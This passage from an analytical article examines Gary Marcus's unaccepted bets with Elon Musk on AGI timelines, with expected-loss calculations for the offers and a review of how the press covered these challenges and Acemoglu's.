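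For the rest, Marcus argued in general terms that machines still make things up and that the smartest people can write prize-winning novels. The point about novels is fair for the tasks on books and screenplays. The point about making things up is weaker, because he and Brundage agreed to judge what is technically feasible at modest cost, whether or not anyone has built it. A system that looks up every citation before filing a legal brief can avoid citing the fake cases that an ordinary chatbot may invent. To defend a count of zero, Marcus would have to show that such systems fail too.

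Todd's findings support critics who think that sceptics are underrating AI. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. This is a reason to check each task on Marcus's list before accepting that AI has done none of them, though it doesn't prove that AI has done any particular one.

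Marcus could be wrong that AI will pass none of the tasks and still beat Brundage, who needs it to pass eight. If AI fails the three tasks on books, screenplays and discoveries, it can pass at most seven. A reader commenting under the bet thought those three tasks went well beyond AGI and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal.

| Offer | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Likely winner |
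|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, original wording | Start or end of 2029 | Open | Musk |
| 2022, with the single-system rule | Start or end of 2029 | Open | Musk, with more doubt |
| 2024 | End of 2025 | Settled | Marcus |
| 2026 | End of 2027 | Open, terms unknown | Marcus, if Musk's words apply literally |

### What the winner's identity leaves unsettled

A win for Musk in 2029 wouldn't show that he was sincere in 2022, because AI would pass or fail the same tasks even if he had picked the date to raise Tesla's share price. The miss in 2025 also doesn't show that he was lying in 2024, since sincere people are often wrong about technology.

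The result would be evidence about sincerity only if sincere forecasters chose better dates. If their dates came true 30% of the time and insincere forecasters' dates 20%, a miss would raise a 50% suspicion of insincerity to 53%, which is about as little as anyone could learn from Musk's silence.

Marcus could win the bet for 2025 and lose the one for 2029, even though he doubted Musk both times for much the same reasons, because the bets have different deadlines. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 should bet against both dates, and if it arrives in 2028 they will win the 2025 bet and lose the 2029 one without having changed their mind. The 2024 test was also much stricter than the 2022 one.

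Both men can also be wrong about the speed of progress, in opposite directions. Musk's 2025 date was too early, and Marcus may have been too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do by 2029. Neither a count of wins nor the net winnings would show this. At even odds and with the sums Marcus himself offered, he would have collected $1 million at the end of 2025 and would stand to lose $100,000 in 2029. He would be $900,000 ahead even if he was wrong about the longer and arguably more important forecast.

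## What challenges do for the challenger and in the press

Marcus hasn't won any money from Musk, but his challenges have brought him plenty of attention. In 2022 his blog had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours, according to Wadhwa and Marcus, who published their own article about the bet in Fortune that same week. An offer can evidently be worth making even if nobody accepts it, and that should affect how much anyone infers from a sum like $1 million.

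### How an offer persuades

A critic who only says that Musk is wrong is easy to ignore. Once the critic offers a bet, Musk seems to owe an answer. He arguably owed one already, since he made the prediction, but most readers won't notice that until somebody asks him a direct question, as Marcus did when he ended his 2024 letter with "Are you in?"

An offer can also give people something definite to argue about. After Marcus published his five tasks in 2022, Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, tweeted that passing such tests would be real progress, and others speculated about which task AI would manage first. Arguments about "AGI by 2029" are rarely that specific, and making them more specific is probably the most useful thing a challenge does. Marcus could have published the same list without offering money, though fewer people would have read it.

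The offer makes silence look bad, too. Wadhwa and Marcus said Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches". Sincere people can have other reasons for not betting, but a reader who accepts that those are the only two choices will take his silence as an admission. The writer at The Next Web took it that way and called Musk the "Chicken Executive Officer" of tech.

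The open letter adds to this pressure because everyone can read it and watch Musk not answer. A private message would have let him negotiate the terms without losing face, so it might have been a better way to get a bet. Marcus may not have had a private way to reach him, and it was reasonable to answer a public prediction in public. Still, Marcus was plainly writing for other readers too. He and Wadhwa wrote that the money symbolised the value of getting people who hype AI to stand by their claims.

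When other people offered to add money in 2022 and 2024, the terms stayed the same, and even the larger sums were trivial to Musk. The higher stakes did change the headline, with The Next Web asking why Musk wouldn't take "a measly $500K bet".

### What an offer costs

A million dollars sounds like a great deal of confidence. But Marcus could lose the money only if Musk accepted and then won. In 2024 the prediction market put the chance of acceptance at 7%. Suppose that Marcus, who was almost sure he would win, had a 1% chance of losing if Musk did accept. At even money, his expected loss was:

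0.07 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $700

His expected winnings were $69,300, so on these figures the offer was close to a free lottery ticket. The $700 can be compared with other offers:

| Offer | Stake | Chance of acceptance | Chance of losing if accepted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus to Musk, 2024 | $1 million | 7% | 1% | $700 |
| The same, raised to $10 million | $10 million | 7% | 1% | $7,000 |
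| The same $1 million, if Musk would accept only with good reason | $1 million | 7% | 10% | $7,000 |
| Marcus to Musk, 2022 | $100,000 | 7% | 96% | $6,720 |
| Marcus's bet with Brundage | $2,000 | 100% | 17% | $340 |

The third row allows for adverse selection, since Musk might have accepted mainly if an unreleased system had impressed him.

The 2022 row assumes that Musk was as unlikely to accept then as in 2024. It also uses the 96% chance of success that Metaculus forecasters gave AI by January 2025, well after the offer. Marcus presumably rated his own chances much higher, but if the forecasters were right, the $100,000 offer had nearly ten times the expected loss of the $1 million one. The Brundage row leaves out both men's promise to donate their stakes anyway. Even so, the accepted $2,000 bet had about half the expected loss of the unaccepted $1 million offer.

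Publicity weakens the signal further. Let q be the chance of acceptance, S the stake, p the challenger's chance of winning and B the value of the attention, which the challenger gets whether or not anyone accepts. An even-money offer is worth making when:

qS(2p − 1) + B > 0

Without publicity, the offer is worth making only if p, the challenger's chance of winning, is above 50%. If the publicity is worth $10,000 to the challenger, a $1 million offer with a 7% chance of acceptance is worth making when p is above 43%. If the publicity is worth more than $70,000, the same offer is worth making even for someone who is certain to lose. Nobody knows what the attention was worth to Marcus. He clearly did expect to win in 2024, but a reader can't tell that from the size of the sum.

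Marcus has a good reply to this. If Musk had written "yes", Marcus would have had to find $1 million or back out in front of everyone who had read the letter. On the figures above, he had about a one in 1,400 chance of losing the money, which someone who isn't a billionaire might reasonably consider a serious risk. Wadhwa and Marcus called the smaller 2022 pool "real money to us". But the money wasn't in escrow, so the offer was backed only by Marcus's reputation.

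Marcus can also point out that he published terms anyone can check. This is the stronger defence, because it doesn't depend on Musk. The five tasks from 2022 put Marcus's own forecast on record, and readers can hold him to it even though no bet exists. That forecast now looks likely to embarrass him, and he deserves credit for taking the risk.

The defence is much weaker for the later offers. He specified no test in 2024, and only the sum is known for the 2026 offer. His stake rose tenfold while the terms became less specific, so the offer with the smallest stake exposed him to the most risk. A challenger who wants a large sum to be taken seriously could deposit the money, name a judge and say how long the offer stands, which would also make it easier to accept.

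### How the press covered the 2022 and 2024 offers

Much of the 2022 coverage came from the challengers themselves. Fortune ran the article by Wadhwa and Marcus as commentary, with a note that the opinions were theirs alone. Dialogue Review's *My $100,000 bet for Elon Musk* also seems, from its title, to be by one of the challengers, and it repeats the Fortune article's story about a Tesla that drove itself into a $3 million jet. The Next Web then quoted the Fortune article at length, including Wadhwa's view that the bet was "terrific, fair and provocative". Anyone counting stories about the bet would therefore overestimate how many journalists had looked into it.

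The Next Web's article was the most partisan of these, but also one of the most useful. It reproduced all five tasks and the winning condition, so readers could judge the offer. It also went through Musk's promises of driverless cars year by year from 2014. Its weakness was the claim that hardly any serious person in the field, apart from investors, would agree with Musk. Forecasters on Metaculus favoured Musk that same month, but the article gave no sign that the question was close.

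VentureBeat (2022) presented the matter as a dispute, but nearly all the quotations are from Marcus, and Musk's view appears only through his tweet. Marcus used the article to make arguments that the bet would never have settled. He said that investors were putting money into the wrong things, that GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 were likely to create "an avalanche of misinformation", and that businesses and policymakers treated AI as magic. He added that things might change "in fifty or even twenty years". None of this is improper, since a critic with a serious argument needs some way to get it into print, and offering the bet evidently gave Marcus one.

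In 2024 press coverage shifted to the money. The Argentine business newspaper El Cronista ran a headline about millionaires lined up against Musk, though the article gives both sums correctly. It also cites a Business Insider interview in which Marcus said he wanted a public discussion with Musk about the real state of AI, but readers can easily miss that beside the $10 million.

A second article in El Cronista badly misreported the bet. It said Marcus had offered the scientific community $1 million, payable to anyone who could refute "his predictions". (The Spanish doesn't make clear whose.) That would be a prize, which many people could try for and only Marcus would have to pay, so Musk would have had nothing to accept or refuse. The article also said Musk had assured people of what he had called a "guess". Its web address, presumably left over from a headline, refers to a $10 billion "secret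 plan" to destroy Musk, but Hankejh had offered $10 million and Marcus had published the whole offer on his blog.

All these errors exaggerate the quarrel. Two articles from one newspaper are too few to show that this is typical, but reporters are likely to err in this direction when the sum of money is what made the story interesting. A reporter who starts from an earlier article should at least check that it describes a bet.

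### Why Acemoglu's challenge travelled further

On Monday, July 27, 2026, Acemoglu challenged Musk to pledge his fortune, and by that Thursday the story had appeared in at least seven languages. Marcus's 2026 offer came five weeks later, and the only known public record of it is a sentence in brackets on his own blog.

Zazoom's *Elon Musk e l’AI la sfida del Nobel Acemoglu* (2026), a repost from the Italian site Open, appeared the same evening. On Tuesday, Colliander's *Nobelpristagare till Musk* (2026) reported the challenge in Swedish, crediting Fortune, as did Agos' *Madem paranın önemi kalmayacağını söylüyorsunuz, servetinizi bağışlayın* (2026) in Turkish. Agos, Istanbul's Armenian weekly, had a particular interest in the story because Acemoglu was born in the city to Armenian parents. Vietnamese, Greek and Chinese reports followed.

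Acemoglu has a Nobel prize, and he named a sum a million times larger than Marcus's, but the biggest difference was probably that Musk replied. Colliander called the reply surprising. Kalaycı (2026), in *Musk, Acemoğlu'nun Bağış Çağrısına Yanıt Verdi*, and Nikitas (2026), in *«Δώρισε το 1 τρισ. δολάρια σου»*, put it in their headlines, and Nikitas wrote that it had caused a sensation. A reply gives reporters a second event to cover, and without one they have nothing new to write after the first day. The Italian headline mentions only the challenge, so Acemoglu would have had some coverage anyway. One case can't separate the effect of the reply from that of the prize and the trillion dollars.

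The story was covered widely but not always accurately. Agos and 孙 pointed out that Musk's promise came without details. Dân trí's *Elon Musk úp mở quyên góp 1.000 tỷ USD* (2026), by contrast, introduced the story as Musk revealing that he might give away his entire fortune before 2036. An AI-generated summary above Nikitas's article in HuffPost Greece says that Musk answered "positively" and refers to his "commitment", though the site warns readers that such summaries may be inaccurate. The summary on Zazoom attributes the prediction for 2036 to "a study", so its readers would not know that Acemoglu was challenging Musk to back his own words.

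Acemoglu also used the challenge to make a broader argument, much as Marcus had in VentureBeat. According to 孙, he wanted the money to go to effective, non-ideological charities identified by a neutral body, and hoped the donation would ease worries about the political and social influence of billionaires. That aim is unrelated to when AI will make money irrelevant. Musk benefited too, because a challenge publicizes the forecast as well as the doubts about it. Kalaycı's article opens with a summary of Musk's view that AI and robots will greatly increase production.

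### Whether reporters repeat the dates unchecked

Marcus argues that the media "very rarely" confronts Musk with his record. He calls the usual article "CEO said a thing", and his example from September 2, 2026 is a piece in the technology publication The Information on Musk's latest forecasts. By his account, the piece explained why Musk wants to build humanoid robots but did not try to evaluate his predictions. Marcus thinks it should have examined Musk's record and questioned his motives, which he writes that political reporters do all the time. This is a critic's description of the article, so anyone repeating the charge should read the article first.

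Other reports from that week support him. On September 1 Musk spoke by video link to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in Asheville, North Carolina. He repeated that AI would be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027, and predicted a billion humanoid robots within ten years. 杨's *马斯克：AI或令全球经济增长20%-30%* and 钛媒体's *马斯克：AI或推动全球经济增长30%* both relay these forecasts to Chinese readers without mentioning his earlier dates or citing a critic. The closest 杨 comes to criticism is noting that Musk rarely shies away from bold predictions.

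Both reports are very short, and some of the coverage was second-hand. Bernama, the Malaysian national news agency, got its report *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026) through the Russian agency Sputnik/RIA Novosti. An editor working on a second-hand report can't question Musk, but could add a sentence about what he predicted in 2024.

The omission matters more than usual here because Musk, according to 杨, was urging regulators to treat new technologies as legal by default. IANS (2026) reported that the G20 members agreed at the time on a set of principles for emerging technology. An official who trusted the 2027 date might well regulate differently from one who knew that an earlier date had passed.

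Trying to write a bet on a forecast can also show that the forecast is unclear. Musk said that AI would probably increase the global economy by 20 to 30%, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year. Bernama reported this as "global economic growth of up to 30 per cent", and The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* reported it as an extra 20 to 30% on global economic growth. These are different claims. If AI makes the economy 20 to 30% larger over ten years, it adds about 2 to 3 percentage points to growth each year, which would be impressive but not unheard of. If it does so in a single year, growth is faster than the 15% that MacAskill and Moll's groups bet on. If it instead raises a growth rate of 3% by 20 to 30%, the new rate is less than 4%. Anyone drafting a bet would have had to ask when the increase would happen, and a reporter can ask the same question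 without betting.

A reporter can put a date in context and still choose the wrong comparison. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described this as an acceleration from previous industry forecasts and compared it with predictions by Amazon's chief technology officer. But the new date was at least a year later than the one Musk himself had guessed in April 2024. He had also said in 2024 that AI would overtake all humans combined (in computing terms) in five years, and at Davos he still said "5 years from now".

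Some reporters do look back at earlier predictions. That same month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) opened *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* by saying that Tesla's robots and driverless cars might start more slowly than Musk's earlier timelines had promised. Gizmodo had done the same for AGI in late 2025. Marcus himself names as exceptions Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, who challenged Musk in an interview, and Ronan Farrow, who challenged OpenAI's Sam Altman in The New Yorker. The Economist interview is probably where Musk said that money wouldn't matter by 2036, so it may also have given Acemoglu his opening.

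Marcus is right that some outlets print Musk's dates without mentioning his record, but a few examples on each side can't settle whether "very rarely" is accurate. He also has an interest in the answer, since a reporter looking for a critic of Musk's forecasts would quite likely call him.

### Measuring the effect on coverage

The 2022 challenge put a dissenting voice and a set of criteria into some stories. Somebody would have to count articles to find out whether the challenges changed how the press covers AGI dates in general.

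The count should include only stories about a new forecast, which would have run whether or not anyone had offered a bet. Stories about the bet nearly always quote the challenger, so including them would make any challenge look effective. For each story, a researcher would record whether it gives the forecaster's earlier dates, quotes a critic, and defines the predicted event. Copies of the same agency report should count as one story.

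A study of how a challenge affects coverage would do better to compare the change in stories about Musk with the change in stories about an executive whom nobody had challenged to a bet. Comparing only stories about Musk from before and after the challenge would also pick up the effects of other events. ChatGPT came out six months after Marcus's first offer and transformed coverage of AI, and when 2025 ended, reporters had a missed date to write about. To reliably detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of stories that mention earlier dates, a researcher would need about 200 stories from before the challenge and 200 from after, plus more for the comparison group.

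After more than four years of challenging Musk in public, Marcus wrote that most of the media couldn't work out what to do about Musk's predictions.

### What a report of an unaccepted bet should contain

A reporter can fit most of the necessary facts into a paragraph or two:

- the forecaster's exact words and their date, with any "guess" or "probably" left in;
- the sum, odds, deadline and winning conditions of the offer, and a plain statement of which of these the challenger left open;
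- who promised the money, and whether anyone has deposited it;
- where the challenger made the offer, or, if the only evidence is the challenger's word, a sentence saying so;
- what the forecaster replied, in their own words, or the date up to which there was no reply;
- whether the reporter asked the forecaster for comment, and any evidence that the forecaster knew of the offer;
- how earlier forecasts by both people turned out;
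- an estimate from someone outside the quarrel of who would win, if one exists;
- what each side stands to gain from the attention.

For Marcus's 2026 offer, a short version could read:

Elon Musk wrote on August 31 that AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level" by the end of 2027. In April 2024 he had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic, says he offered to bet Musk $1 million against the new prediction and had no response by September 2. His article doesn't specify the odds, winning conditions or judge. In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a smaller bet, on AGI by 2029, which forecasters expect Musk would win.
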